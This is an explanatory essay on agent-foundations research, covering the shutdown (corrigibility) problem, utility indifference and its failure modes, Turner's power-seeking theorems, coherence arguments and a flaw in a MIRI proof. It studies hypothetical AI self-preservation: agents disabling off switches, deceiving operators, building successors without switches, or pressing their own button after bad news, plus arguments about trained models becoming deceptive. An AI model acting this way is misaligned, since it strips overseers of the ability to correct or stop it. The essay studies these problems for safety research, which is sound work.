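Soares was worried partly because developers can build powerful AI without understanding any of this. Evolution produced human intelligence without a theory of it, and people now use birth control even though evolution selected only for reproductive success. Developers who train a system by gradient descent might likewise get one with different goals from those they trained it to pursue. He also expected the work to be slow, because researchers would have to clear up some confusions before starting on others. Kosoy, by contrast, has a list of problems that people can work on in parallel.

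### Simple cores

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, had put the case more sharply two years earlier in an email before a grant review of MIRI's papers. The email is an appendix to Soares's *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (2016).

Yudkowsky described several gaps that researchers have to cross. At first people joke that they want AIs to have an off switch but that it might be dangerous to be the one holding it. Then they realise there is an open problem behind the joke. Next they solve it in theory, for a machine with unlimited computing power. Much later, they find a solution that works with the machine learning methods then in use. He thought progress in AI safety looked mainly like progress in conceptual clarity, and that much of the benefit came from getting more people past the joking stage. A graduate student who has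 seen one simple idea fail knows not to walk "directly into the whirling razor blades", and getting to that point takes no complicated mathematics.

He expected any technique usable in a safe AI to have a very simple core. It would take three paragraphs to explain, and a reviewer who hadn't struggled with the problem for years would think it was obvious. Somebody might later write a book of difficult results about the core, as Judea Pearl did for causal models, whose basic idea is simple, but the complicated parts wouldn't carry over to real AIs. The main benefit to the world would come from stating problems crisply enough for others to see that they were open, and then from the simpler properties of the solutions.

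If the aim is to remove confusion, a mathematician shouldn't be proud that a proof is hard. Yudkowsky wrote that where MIRI's current solution to a problem looked hard, its researchers were "flailing around" and grasping at complicated results to improve their understanding slightly. If he is right, the N⁶ in Kosoy's regret bound won't matter to anyone who builds an AI, though her idea that a learner can avoid traps by taking only actions a safe adviser might take could still matter.

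However, researchers often find the simple core only after much flailing, which is consistent with Yudkowsky's argument. The argument is also a prediction about solutions that didn't exist when he made it. The example of causal models makes the prediction plausible, but some engineering problems never turn out to have a simple core.

### The off switch

Soares includes "we could just unplug it" among the remarks from 1998 that now sound confused. An agent with almost any goal will achieve less of it if somebody switches the agent off. An agent capable enough to understand this has a reason to disable the switch, deceive the people near it, or build a second agent without a switch.

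Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford, made the first technical proposal in *Utility indifference* (2010). He imagined a person ready to detonate explosives and destroy an AI at the first sign of betrayal. A clever AI would take control of the detonator first. Armstrong suggested adjusting the AI's utility function so that it valued futures with an explosion exactly as much, on average, as futures without one, and would therefore gain nothing by going after the detonator. He proved that before the explosion such an agent would make the same decisions whatever the chance of an explosion. He also warned that an AI that redesigned itself might undermine the scheme.

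Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, turned the off switch into a precise problem. An agent acts, its programmers press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. The programmers have one utility function for normal work and another that rewards shutting down. They want to combine the two so that the agent:

1. shuts down if someone presses the button;
2. has no incentive to prevent a press;
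3. has no incentive to cause one;
4. builds other agents only if those agents obey shutdown commands too;
5. otherwise pursues its normal goal.

Suppose we give the agent a fixed reward for shutting down. Carrying on is worth 10 to it, shutting down is worth 4, and the programmers will press the button half the time, so it expects 7. It would give up 1 to disable the button, because that leaves it with 9. If shutting down is worth 20 instead, the agent would prefer to shut down and might alarm the programmers to make them press the button. A reward of exactly 10 removes both incentives, but only until the value of carrying on changes.

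Soares and his co-authors therefore used a variation on Armstrong's idea, in which the reward for shutting down adjusts itself. If someone presses the button, the agent gets its shutdown utility plus a correction:

correction = expected normal utility without a press − expected shutdown utility with a press

The agent now expects the same total whether or not anyone presses the button, and Soares and colleagues proved that it won't give up anything to change the chance of a press.

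But the correction also compensates the agent for damage that the agent itself causes. An agent writing software for heavy machinery on a building site, for example, could save a little effort by leaving out the code that stops the machines when someone presses the button.

| | Machines that stop | Machines that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Normal utility without a press | 100 | 101 |
| Shutdown utility with a press | 0 | −1,000,000 |
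| Correction | 100 | 1,000,101 |
| Total with a press | 100 | 101 |

The agent chooses the machines that don't stop, and it would do so however large the disaster. This violates the fourth requirement. Yudkowsky and Benya Fallenstein had found the same flaw in Armstrong's original proposal. *Utility indifference*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital, concludes that you should never put a minus sign in front of a utility function.

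The agent also behaves as though nobody will ever press the button. Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the agent values this plan at 10. It therefore has an incentive to press its own button after any bad news, as if that could prevent the bad news.

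Soares and colleagues thought a different treatment of conditional reasoning might fix the problem with the coin. The problem with the machines looked harder, because the fourth requirement conflicted with the fifth. If an agent is meant to pursue its normal goal fully until someone presses the button, how much of that goal should it give up to keep the button working? People who say "just unplug it" generally haven't got as far as this question, which is why Yudkowsky could write that Armstrong's proposal "completely failed to work" and still count it as a lot of progress.

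One of the other failed repairs, according to Arbital, was to have the agent act as though the chance of a button press were fixed, say at 25%. If an asteroid is almost certain to hit the Earth, the agent can commit to pressing the button if and only if the asteroid hits. Since it treats a press as having a 25% chance, it then acts as though it had cut the chance of an impact to 25%.

This is much like Christiano's loop of proposing an algorithm and looking for a story in which it fails. But Christiano wants an algorithm for which nobody can find such a story, while Yudkowsky thinks a failed proposal is useful if people learn from how it failed.

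A narrower version of the problem did have a simple answer. Armstrong and Laurent Orseau asked whether learners that can't modify themselves would learn to avoid interruptions. Standard Q-learning doesn't, because it values each situation by the best action available there and ignores whether it was interrupted. A related algorithm, SARSA, learns from the action it actually took next and may come to avoid interruptions, but a small change fixes this. Engineers already use both algorithms, so the answer applies to methods used in practice. The result covers only the second and third of the five requirements, though, since these learners can't build successors or rewrite their own code.

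### Between mathematics and science

Alex Altair's *Agent foundations* gives a reason to hope that theorists can do for agency in general what MIRI tried to do for the off switch. Scientists usually observe a phenomenon and look for the laws behind it. With AI, Altair argues, we already know the laws, which are the mathematics of computation and the details of the learning algorithms, and we want to know what will follow from them, such as how many systems will start to seek power. He therefore thinks the field lacks understanding rather than data. Chemists needed experiments because everyday experience fits many theories of matter. But he believes that decades of living among people and long conversations with other researchers have given him enough information about agents.

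Altair's main comparison is with the theory of computation. He thinks Charles Babbage's contemporaries could have worked out that theory without knowing about transistors, if they had needed it to save the world. He doubts Archimedes could have, because nothing in Archimedes's life would have suggested the idea of a computing machine. This concession weakens the argument, because a theorist in Archimedes's position with respect to agency would lack some experience that suggests the right concept, and would have no obvious way to notice the lack.

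Alex Altair has also considered how the field might acquire shared methods. In a published conversation, he and Elizabeth discuss a plan to study how this happened in chaos theory, which he thinks is similar to agent foundations because both are closer to mathematics than to science. He suggests that a paradigm could be described as just a set of methods that people generally agree will solve problems, and that a branch of mathematics can have one.

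Agent foundations doesn't have shared methods yet, and its researchers don't even agree on what to study. In November 2025, a reader of Altair's essay wrote a follow-up proposing that the field may really be looking for a theory of "outcome influencing systems" rather than of agents. Without shared methods, it is hard to say how researchers could determine whether that is an improvement.

### Clarity and the feeling of clarity

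People often feel that they understand something when they don't. A mathematician can check a proof, and a physicist can compare a calculation with a measurement, but it is much less clear how anyone can check that they are no longer confused. Soares admitted in 2018 that outsiders would have to judge MIRI's progress mostly by abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations of what the new understanding made possible.

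He suggested that real deconfusion spreads. In 1998, he wrote, conversations about dangerous AI went round in circles, whereas by 2018 a fourteen-year-old could skip those conversations by reading Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. But mistakes spread too. Eighteenth-century chemists explained burning as the release of a substance called phlogiston and taught this theory to their students, who used it and passed it on. So if nobody else can learn an idea, it is probably still confused, but people can also learn a clear idea that is wrong.

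MIRI's record on this test is mixed. Its arguments about the danger of AI reached a large audience, but its technical ideas spread much less. In 2016 Soares found it "really difficult" to convey the reasoning behind the intuitions that guided MIRI's choice of problems, and he hoped that a track record of solving or failing to solve those problems would eventually let people judge objectively. Two years later he was still meeting people who had read MIRI's papers and deeply misunderstood the reasons for them.

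It is better evidence if a vague worry turns into a problem that strangers can work on. The shutdown problem passes this test:

- *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* shows that no agent can robustly satisfy both a weak form of indifference to shutdown and a basic condition on making sensible bets.
- *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) defines rewards that guarantee corrigible behaviour in a game where an assistant can disable its off switch, wait for a human's decision or shut itself down.
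- *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a way to modify any goal so that it meets four of the five requirements from 2015, with an extension for the one about building other agents.

*A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* also gives some support to Yudkowsky's idea of simple cores. It explains the 2015 results as straightforward consequences of maximising expected utility, and tells readers not to be surprised if they seem simple.

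However, people still disagree about what the problem is. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) replaces the button with any request to shut down, and allows the right behaviour to depend on the circumstances. It also drops a requirement that seemed essential in 2015, that an agent must not cause its own shutdown, because we might want an agent to encourage people to shut it down if its actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe. Stating the problem precisely was progress because it made this disagreement possible, but it did not guarantee that the statement was right.

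The same is true of *logical induction*, Soares's favourite evidence that MIRI had become less confused. Ordinary probability theory has no good way to describe uncertainty about mathematical facts. The definition of π determines whether a distant digit is 5, but someone who hasn't calculated that digit should give 5 a probability of about one in ten. Soares wrote that a few years before 2018 nobody could write down a theory of how to assign such probabilities sensibly, even in principle, and that MIRI now could. He cared about this change more than about any particular theorem or algorithm in the paper. He readily agreed that machine learning researchers had no use for the theory, and said it wasn't meant to be useful to them.

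Adam Shimi's *Traps of Formalization in Deconfusion* (2021) warns against requiring a formal definition before counting anyone as deconfused. Shimi, who was trained in mathematics and theoretical computer science, noticed that he tended to prefer an inaccurate formal version of an idea to the informal original, and then to forget the original. If we had formalised "reasons about the real world" too early, we might have stopped wondering about the hunter-gatherer.

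Even real clarity may not help anyone build a safe AI. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path to Artificial Intelligence Safety*, collected the published arguments about MIRI's research. They distinguish a precise theory, which further theories can build on, from an imprecise one, which is more like a useful analogy. Being much less confused might be enough, so the case for deconfusion doesn't require a precise theory. Rohin Shah replied that an imprecise theory can't support all the steps between understanding agency and aligning an actual system. Rice and Manheim also report Richard Ngo's objection that other research, including work on present-day machine learning, clears up confusion too. MIRI's researchers would need some reason to think their way was faster.

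### What became of the programme

In 2018 MIRI was optimistic about a second line of research it had started the year before, in which engineers wrote software to test the researchers' intuitions. MIRI kept most of the results private. The aim was still deconfusion, and MIRI reported that this work seemed to "give out its own guideposts" more than the older mathematics did. None of the researchers expected the work to die out soon, and some hoped it might eventually lead to a way to attack the whole list of basic alignment problems.

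In December 2020 Soares wrote that the effort had largely failed, because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. The people who knew the work best had felt in 2018 that it was going well, which is a problem for anyone who relies on researchers' own sense of progress. It counts in their favour that they admitted the failure. If deconfusion were only a pleasant feeling, we might expect its practitioners to go on announcing success. But they judged it by how much hope they had left, and outsiders who hadn't seen the work couldn't check whether they were right to stop.

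By 2022 the two men were discouraged about their alignment research in general. A colleague at MIRI, who hadn't checked the wording with them, said they thought some of it had been fruitful, but that results were coming too slowly to matter before somebody built a dangerously capable AI. Theorists who expected to have more time could accept this judgement about speed and still carry on, as some of MIRI's researchers did.

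From 2023, MIRI worked mainly on policy and public communication, aiming for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. It continued to fund some research, but at a lower priority. Soares and Yudkowsky had come to believe that people should find ways to make themselves more intelligent before attempting the technical problem.

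## Do the theorems describe the AI systems people build?

MIRI's researchers feared that somebody would prove a theorem correctly from the wrong definitions and then apply it to a real machine. A well-known theorem about AI and power has started an argument over this kind of mistake. Its first author now thinks that his framing of it misleads people about trained networks, though the argument isn't about the proof.

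### A robot with four places to end up

Alignment researchers often argue that an AI with almost any goal would seek power, because money, influence and staying switched on help with almost anything. Bostrom gave the best-known statement of this *instrumental convergence thesis*. Sceptics reply that it pictures machines as human. Turner, Smith and colleagues tried to clarify the dispute with a proof in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), published at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2021.

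The formal model in these theorems is a Markov decision process, which consists of a list of states, a list of actions, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. A reward function gives every state a number and represents the agent's goal. A policy specifies what to do in each state, and it is optimal if no other policy earns more reward.

A small example shows how the theorem works. At the end of its shift, a robot can turn left, where someone will switch it off for good, or right into a corridor. From the corridor it can go to the kitchen, the garage or the workshop, where it then stays forever. The robot's goal is to maximize its average reward over the long run, so only where it ends up matters.

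Suppose we pick the robot's goal by drawing a random reward for each of the four end states in the same way. Each end state is then equally likely to be the best, so being switched off is best for a quarter of goals. For the other three quarters, the optimal policy is to turn right. With a thousand end states, that share rises to 99.9%. The robot stays on because, for most goals, the best end state is one it can reach only by staying on, not because it has a survival instinct.

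The proof doesn't need random numbers. If turning left is best for a goal, swapping the reward for being switched off with the reward for the workshop makes the workshop best, so the robot should turn right. Different goals stay different after the swap, so turning right is best for at least as many goals as turning left. Turning right is also best for goals that give the kitchen or the garage the highest reward, so it is best for more goals overall.

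Turner and colleagues proved a general version. If the end states down one path include a copy of those down another, then at least as many goals favour the first path as the second, provided the two sets don't overlap with the agent's other options. In their Pac-Man example, a ghost will kill the player if they go left, while the other directions lead to thousands of other outcomes. Most goals therefore favour not going left, even though most of those goals look nothing like the game's usual score.

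In the theorem, "most goals" means most of the ways to rearrange a given set of rewards among the end states. Suppose a designer gives a reward of 10 for being switched off, and 3, 2 and 1 for the three rooms. We can assign those four numbers to the four end states in 24 ways, and 18 of them give the 10 to a room. The designer's actual choice is one of the other six, so the robot turns left to be switched off.

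The result also depends on how much the agent cares about the future. A robot that cares only about the next moment compares being switched off with standing in the corridor, and each is better for half of all goals. Turner and colleagues also have theorems for agents that care less about the future, but those theorems require symmetries that are harder to find in realistic environments.

### Measuring power

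To connect these results with power, Turner and colleagues needed a definition. They define the power of a state as how well an agent starting there could do, on average, over many possible goals:

power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over goals of [V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the most reward the agent can collect from state s onwards, with later rewards discounted by γ as in Kosoy's theorem. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for being in s, because the agent can no longer change it. The factor in front makes results comparable across different values of γ.

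If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, the robot's power is ½ once it is off, the average of a single draw. In the corridor, its power is ¾, the average of the best of three draws. A robot that turns right is therefore seeking power in the formal sense as well as the ordinary one.

The conclusion that optimal agents tend to seek power does not follow trivially from the definition of power. Turner and colleagues describe an environment where one action leads to a state with power ¾ and another to a state with power ⅔. The second action is optimal for two thirds of random goals, because going through the more powerful state is a detour for most of them. Whether power-seeking is optimal therefore depends on the layout of the environment. An early critic accepted that most environments people worry about may have the symmetries the theorems require, but did not see support for that claim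 in the paper.

### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem covers optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe. Turner and colleagues pointed out that many real tasks are only partly observable and that trained systems are rarely optimal. They expected their main conclusions to generalise, but said they had not proved that superintelligent AI would seek power. They only conjectured that patient agents would tend to gather resources at other agents' expense, and said they didn't yet formally understand when seeking power disempowers others.

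An appendix to the paper shows how much the assumption of optimality can matter. Some policy buys the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that you therefore have the power to win the lottery. In a similar example, an agent faces a fork. The left path leads to two end states, both easy to reach. The right path leads to three, but two of them each require one exact action, and the number of possible actions has ten billion digits. An optimal agent has more options on the right, but an agent that learns by trial and error will almost certainly never find the two rare actions, so in practice it has two options on the left and only one on the right.

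The theorem also gives no probability that developers will build an agent with any particular goal. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that designers usually try to specify good rewards, and added that it may be hard to specify ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. The second point may well be true, but it is an informal claim about designers, and the count of 18 in 24 doesn't support it.

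### What Turner came to think

The paper helped people who had to persuade sceptics. One of them told Turner that they had often pointed DeepMind researchers to it, because a formal NeurIPS paper was a much better reference for that audience than an older informal essay on AI's basic drives. Thorstad (2026) similarly writes in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that informal arguments had failed to convince people, so a growing number of theorists tried to prove the point, mostly by building on Turner's model.

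Turner later wrote that he had misdirected thousands of hours into proving power-seeking theorems. He blames the idea that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by reward, produces a system that tries to maximise reward. In the formal model, the agent does maximise reward by definition. In training, reward does a different job. In a simple form of the method, each step changes the network's parameters by

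learning rate × advantage × gradient of log π(action | situation)

where π is the probability that the network takes the action, and the advantage measures how much better than expected things went. A large advantage makes the network more likely to repeat what it did. Reward therefore controls how strongly training reinforces each action, and nothing in the equation requires the finished network to represent reward or want it. The network might still come to want it. Turner thinks the best argument for this is that human brains learn partly by reward, and people often care about something close to it.

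He also objects to counting arguments. He has called himself "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments", and has written two papers of them. His example, taken from other critics, is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 sums. There are 100 million possible sums and 19,999 possible answers to each, so the number of functions that get all 992 right has more than 430 million digits. Nearly all of those functions get the remaining sums wrong. If training picked one at random, the network would fail on new sums, but it did well on them.

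Turner aims this example mainly at a related argument, that training will probably produce a deceptive AI because more deceptive models than honest ones fit the data. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic replied that one should count settings of a network's parameters rather than functions, since many settings can produce the same function. Turner accepts that this would be the better count but says nobody understands parameter space well enough to make it. (Murfet's group tries to measure this quantity with the learning coefficient.) The example shows that training is much more likely to produce some of the functions that fit the data than others. That removes one reason for alarm, but it doesn't show that the safe functions are the more likely ones.

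Turner is still proud of the paper and thinks it was well written within its scope, but he has added disclaimers about reward. He prefers a 2022 sequel he wrote with Prasad Tadepalli, which drops the assumption of optimality. They found that the argument requires only a *retargetable* procedure, one that someone can aim at different outcomes by changing a goal or some other setting.

The robot example shows why this is enough. Suppose the robot picks the better of two randomly chosen end states instead of the best one overall. Over all 24 arrangements of the rewards, it still ends up switched off only a quarter of the time, because the procedure treats that outcome the same as the others. The same is true of a robot that always picks the worst end state.

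Turner thinks this version might apply to realistic training. It is closer, but it still relies on treating outcomes alike. Developers don't assign rewards to outcomes at random, and they may train a model specifically to accept being switched off. A network trained on human writing also starts with many associations about shutdown, some of which might make it comply and others make it resist. To apply the theorem to such a network, someone would have to show that these influences are weak or cancel out.

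### From useful to pursued

Even a theorem that covered trained networks would leave several steps to disaster. Thorstad breaks the argument into three claims:

1. *Goal realisation*: some things, such as power, would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals.
2. *Goal pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
3. *Catastrophic goal pursuit*: they would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

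An agent with several goals may turn down something useful because getting it would set back its other goals too much. Thorstad wants money because it would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. He concludes that neither the informal arguments nor Turner's theorem establishes the third claim.

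The theorem allows for agents with scruples like Thorstad's, since a reward function can assign low reward to any state reached by robbery. But it counts such functions no more heavily than any others. Whether developers will produce agents with these scruples depends on training.

Thorstad's evidence on that question is weaker than his logic. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. He takes this as a sign that language models understand instructions too well to misread them so badly. But the worry about advanced AI does not depend on it misunderstanding what people want. A model's answer to a hypothetical question is also a poor guide to what it will do as an agent during a long task.

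### Must a capable agent maximise anything?

Turner's first theorem assumes that the agent maximises a number. *Coherence arguments* are supposed to justify this assumption by showing that any sufficiently capable agent must act as if it maximises expected utility, because others could exploit it if it didn't.

Suppose someone prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry, and a cherry to an apple, and will pay a penny each time to swap a fruit for one they prefer. They start with the apple and pay to swap it for the cherry, then the cherry for the banana, then the banana for the apple. They now have the apple again and three pence less. Anyone offering these trades could repeat them until the person had no money left.

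In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences satisfy a few axioms, then there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the option with higher expected utility. One axiom rules out circular preferences, like those of the fruit buyer. Another, called *completeness*, requires that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. The theorem doesn't show that a capable agent must satisfy the axioms. That takes a separate argument, which is harder to make for completeness.

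Suppose you have no preference between a job in Paris that pays £50,000 and a very different job in London. If you were exactly indifferent, an extra £1,000 for the Paris job would make you prefer it. But many people would still have no preference, so their preferences are incomplete, and no utility function can represent them.

Someone could exploit these preferences too, unless you follow a simple rule of never accepting an option that is worse than one you have already given up. Suppose you hold an offer of the Paris job at £51,000. A recruiter persuades you to swap it for the London job, which you don't mind, and then offers to swap that for the Paris job at £50,000, which you don't mind either. Making both swaps would lose you £1,000 a year. The rule blocks the second swap, and you still don't need a utility function.

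A defender of coherence arguments can reply that the rule changes the agent. Once you have given up Paris at £51,000, you treat London as better than Paris at £50,000, so you behave more and more like someone with complete preferences. An agent might also gain by settling its undecided preferences in advance. Both points are fair, but they concern what an agent might become after many choices or under pressure to do better. Whether training puts that kind of pressure on a network is an empirical question.

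The conclusion may also be weaker than it seems. A robot that only twitches maximises a utility function that gives 1 to twitching and 0 to everything else, and any behaviour maximises some function of this kind. To predict anything, a theorist has to restrict the functions, for example to ones that depend only on where the agent ends up, and then someone has to check that the restriction fits the system in question.

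### Does intelligence have simple laws?

Both cases raise the question of how much any compact theory of agents can explain about a large, messy network. Richard Ngo used the phrase *realism about rationality* for the habit of treating intelligence as something governed by simple, discoverable laws, like those of physics.

In a discussion of Ngo's view, a commenter defended the habit with a story about two groups of astronomers. One group assumes that planets must follow a simple rule and tries circles. The other insists that nature is too complicated for rules. The first group is wrong about circles, but its successors eventually work out the orbits, because the second group has no way to make progress. Ngo agreed about planets, but imagined the same conversation among sociologists who study happiness, or investors who want to know why start-ups succeed. In those fields, he argued, people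 who distrust simple rules can make progress by experiment, while the others may spend a long time writing ever more elegant equations based on unjustified simplifications.

Ngo stated the objection well, but he now largely endorses the position he had criticised. He thinks people should treat sociology and ethics much more like physics.

The dispute revived in 2025 in the comments on Altair's essay on agent foundations. One reader argued that mathematics gives an unearned appearance of rigour to claims about the real world, because people are tempted to extend the certainty of a proof to the thing its symbols stand for. The reader thinks famous successes make the temptation worse, since we hear about the abstract mathematics that turned out to describe nature but not about the far larger amount that never described anything. For every simple model that predicts well, vastly more look similar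 and fail, and we can tell them apart only by testing them against evidence.

The reader also quoted Soares, who expects the first minds people build to be a "terrible spaghetti-code mess" with no clearly separate goal. If he is right, a theory of tidy agents may not apply to the machines that matter most for safety. The reader had earlier asked what coherence arguments prove about behaviour, and now asked Altair whether he could answer that without new data.

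Another commenter compared agent foundations to string theory, which critics call untestable because it concerns energies that no experiment can reach. The commenter said that agent-foundations researchers similarly study ideal superintelligences, and that researchers in both fields use what we can observe mainly to fit their models. One agent-foundations researcher called this a misconception and said the aim was a theory of agency that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems, and the commenter asked for examples of such predictions.

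Defenders also argue from history. One listed concepts that came from thinking rather than new experiments: Einstein's analysis of simultaneity, Turing's machines, Leo Szilard's explanation of why a tiny demon sorting molecules couldn't produce free energy, and Erwin Schrödinger's prediction that genes would consist of an "aperiodic crystal", a regular structure without exact repetition. DNA turned out to fit that description well. The defender added that most experiments are forgotten too, and that a few successes can be worth many failures.

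The long comment's author replied that these ideas lasted because scientists later checked them against the world, corrected them, and threw out their rivals. Most of the examples are also philosophical thought experiments, not theorems. This seems right, but it answers someone who refuses ever to test a theory, and Altair doesn't refuse. He wrote that he constantly worries about whether his assumptions match reality, and that he intends to apply any theory that makes strong claims. After more than three years he doesn't have one yet, and he wouldn't be surprised if it took several more. So the disagreement is mostly about how long a theorist can sensibly go without a test. Waiting was safe for Schrödinger because nothing terrible would have happened if he had been wrong.

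A third reader thought that nobody can know in advance what kind of theory agency needs. It might be like the theory of computation, or like biology, where surprising facts often come before the theory. Kleiber's law, for instance, states that an animal's energy use grows as the ¾ power of its mass, so an animal 10,000 times heavier uses only about 1,000 times as much energy. Researchers had this observed pattern to explain, and later derived it from the geometry of the networks that carry resources around the body.

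Some people would do without a general theory of alignment. *nicholas decker in hell*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, quotes the economics blogger Nicholas Decker, who compares alignment to aviation safety. He argues that there is no grand theory of why aircraft crash, only a long series of small problems that engineers fix, and that nobody will find anything deep about AI without working on actual systems. The comparison works well for failures that people survive and can investigate, but is less reassuring about a failure that leaves nobody able to investigate. Concern about that kind of failure is what first led people to seek a theory.

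### Attacks outside the proof

Cryptographers have long dealt with the gap between a proof and a working system, and Wei Dai asked Christiano why that experience didn't make him much more pessimistic about alignment.

The earlier example of the general shows how an attack can succeed without contradicting a proof. With semantic security, an eavesdropper can't identify the message by encrypting both words and comparing the results, but the usual definition doesn't require the system to hide a message's length. "Attack" has six letters and "wait" has four, so if the encrypted message shows its length, the eavesdropper knows which word the general sent. An attacker might also measure how long the general's computer takes to decrypt messages, or steal the key.

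Christiano answered that such attacks rarely surprise theorists. He guessed that for almost any practical system with a supposed proof of security, someone like him, with a background in theory but no special expertise, could quickly describe attacks that the proof doesn't rule out. In his experience, engineers leave these gaps open mainly because they don't care enough about security to close them. He had written security proofs that ruled out large classes of attacks without trying to cover everything, and he didn't think serious readers expected more.

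He admitted that he might become more pessimistic if someone walked him through concrete cases where an analysis had gone wrong in subtle and surprising ways. He also doubted the analogy with cryptography, because cryptographers have to defend against enemies who already exist, whereas alignment researchers are mostly trying to avoid creating one.

If Christiano is right about his game, people can also play it with alignment theorems. Anyone who publishes a theorem could list the failures it doesn't rule out. Kosoy's theorem about asking for help doesn't cover an adviser who sometimes makes irreversible mistakes. Turner's doesn't cover impatient agents or developers who deliberately reward shutdown. Such a list would show readers which assumptions they need to check in a real system.

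But the game covers only the gaps that people can think of. Before using an algorithm whose failure would be catastrophic, Christiano would also want proofs of whatever properties people can prove, demonstrations of what happens when key assumptions fail, deliberate attempts to break the system, and training runs under the worst conditions that the safety argument's assumptions allow.

### A prediction that could fail

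The most direct way to show that a theorem describes real networks is to use it to make a prediction about them that could turn out to be false. A speaker who surveyed agent foundations for a university audience in Tokyo asked why researchers so rarely do this, now that they have language models to study. The speaker wanted to know, for example, whether a model updates its beliefs the way Kosoy's infra-Bayesian theory describes. In most of the work the speaker had seen, researchers just asked models how they would act in philosophers' puzzles, which doesn't require a mathematical theory of agency.

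In the argument over string theory, one researcher did offer a test. AIXI gives extra weight to simpler programs, which produces a *universal distribution* over strings of symbols, in which a string is likely if short programs generate it. The researcher had predicted that language models would continue strings from this distribution reasonably well without any special training, and apparently they do. The researcher also cited 2025 work by Peter Bloem, who found that training a model first on data of roughly this kind makes it better at predicting ordinary text.

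These results are encouraging, because the idea came from the theory of ideal agents and the models could have failed the test. But the researcher called the connection very loose and was working on a better example. "Reasonably good" is an easy standard, and people who had never heard of AIXI might also expect a powerful pattern-finder to continue patterns. The tests of singular learning theory and ARC's estimates checked more exact predictions, about jumps during training and how errors shrink with width. All these tests concern learning and prediction, and none shows whether a model will let people switch it off.

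Researchers could test whether Turner's theorem describes trained networks by building small worlds with two, four and ten end states, one of which is shutdown, and training many networks in each world on randomly chosen goals. If the networks behave like optimal agents, about 50%, 75% and 90% of them should avoid shutdown. Large departures from these figures would show that the theorem does not describe trained networks even in the conditions that suit it best.

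A test on language models would be more informative but harder to interpret, because developers don't choose goals at random. Researchers could keep a model's instructions the same and vary how much it could still do if it stayed on. If the theorem's reasoning applies, the model should resist shutdown more often when staying on would let it do more. If the rate of resistance stayed the same, there would be little reason to cite the theorem when discussing that model. If it rose, researchers would still have to find out whether the model was weighing its options or imitating the many stories in which a machine refuses to be switched off.

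## How often have proofs and unproved arguments been wrong?

The argument over Turner's theorem took its proof for granted. But people make mistakes in proofs, and alignment theorists have made some.

### A gap in Lemma 7

*Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (2016), by researchers at MIRI, studies a forecaster that predicts the results of long computations and learns only later whether it was right. The paper explains why the usual methods fail when these delays can grow without limit. In a simplified version of its example, the forecaster has to predict a fair coin toss 10 times before seeing the result, then a second toss 100 times and a third 1,000 times. If the third toss is heads, a rival who always says "heads" has been right 1,000 times in a row, which outweighs all the earlier results. A method that adds up all past errors will then favor the rival, although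 the best prediction was 50% throughout.

The paper's algorithm, EvOp, avoids this by counting only one prediction per toss. The main theorem is that if one of the available forecasters is the best possible, EvOp's predictions will approach that forecaster's. Lemma 7, a step in the proof, is roughly that a rival can't gain an unlimited lead over the best forecaster by luck.

In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), an expert reviewer found several gaps in the proof of this lemma. For example, the proof needed each comparison between forecasters to be fair, given what was known just before it. As written, "what was known" seemed to include the total number of comparisons, which can depend on later results. Knowing that number can make a fair comparison unfair. Suppose we toss a fair coin until it lands tails and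 then stop. The first toss is equally likely to be heads or tails, but anyone who knows that there will be a second toss knows that the first one lands heads.

The other main gap was that the proof used an inequality that limits the chance of a big lead after a fixed number of comparisons, but the number of comparisons itself depended on chance. For example, heads has only about a 5% chance of being at least six ahead after ten tosses of a fair coin, but someone who can keep tossing for as long as they like will eventually see heads six ahead.

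The reviewer suggested finding an upper limit on the chance that a rival has a big lead after each fixed number of comparisons, then adding up these limits. The sum stays small because EvOp gives the forecaster it is judging a small bonus at every comparison, so a rival who takes longer must overcome a larger total bonus. For example, if the chance of a big lead starts at 1% and falls by a tenth with each comparison, the total can't exceed 10%. Requiring a larger lead can make this total as small as we like.

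Soares agreed that the proof was "a bit lax". His colleague Jessica Taylor posted clarifications, confirming that the definitions use only what has been observed before each prediction. She also confirmed that the sequence is a Markov chain (its next step depends on the past only through its present state), which the reviewer said the authors had assumed without proof. The revised paper includes a more careful definition and deals with the second gap as the reviewer suggested.

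The revised proof still contains a false step. It has a separate bound for each whole number m, where two forecasters must differ by at least 1/m for a comparison to count. To get a single bound, it replaces the factor

1/(1 − e^(−c/m²))

with 1/(1 − e^(−c)), where c is a positive constant, on the grounds that m is at least 1. But this makes the factor smaller, which isn't allowed in an upper bound. If c is 1 and m is 10, the first factor is about 100 and the second is about 1.6. The repair is easy, because the factor grows only about as fast as m² and multiplies a term that shrinks exponentially. The lemma therefore survives, but an expert review and a round of corrections still left an invalid line in its proof.

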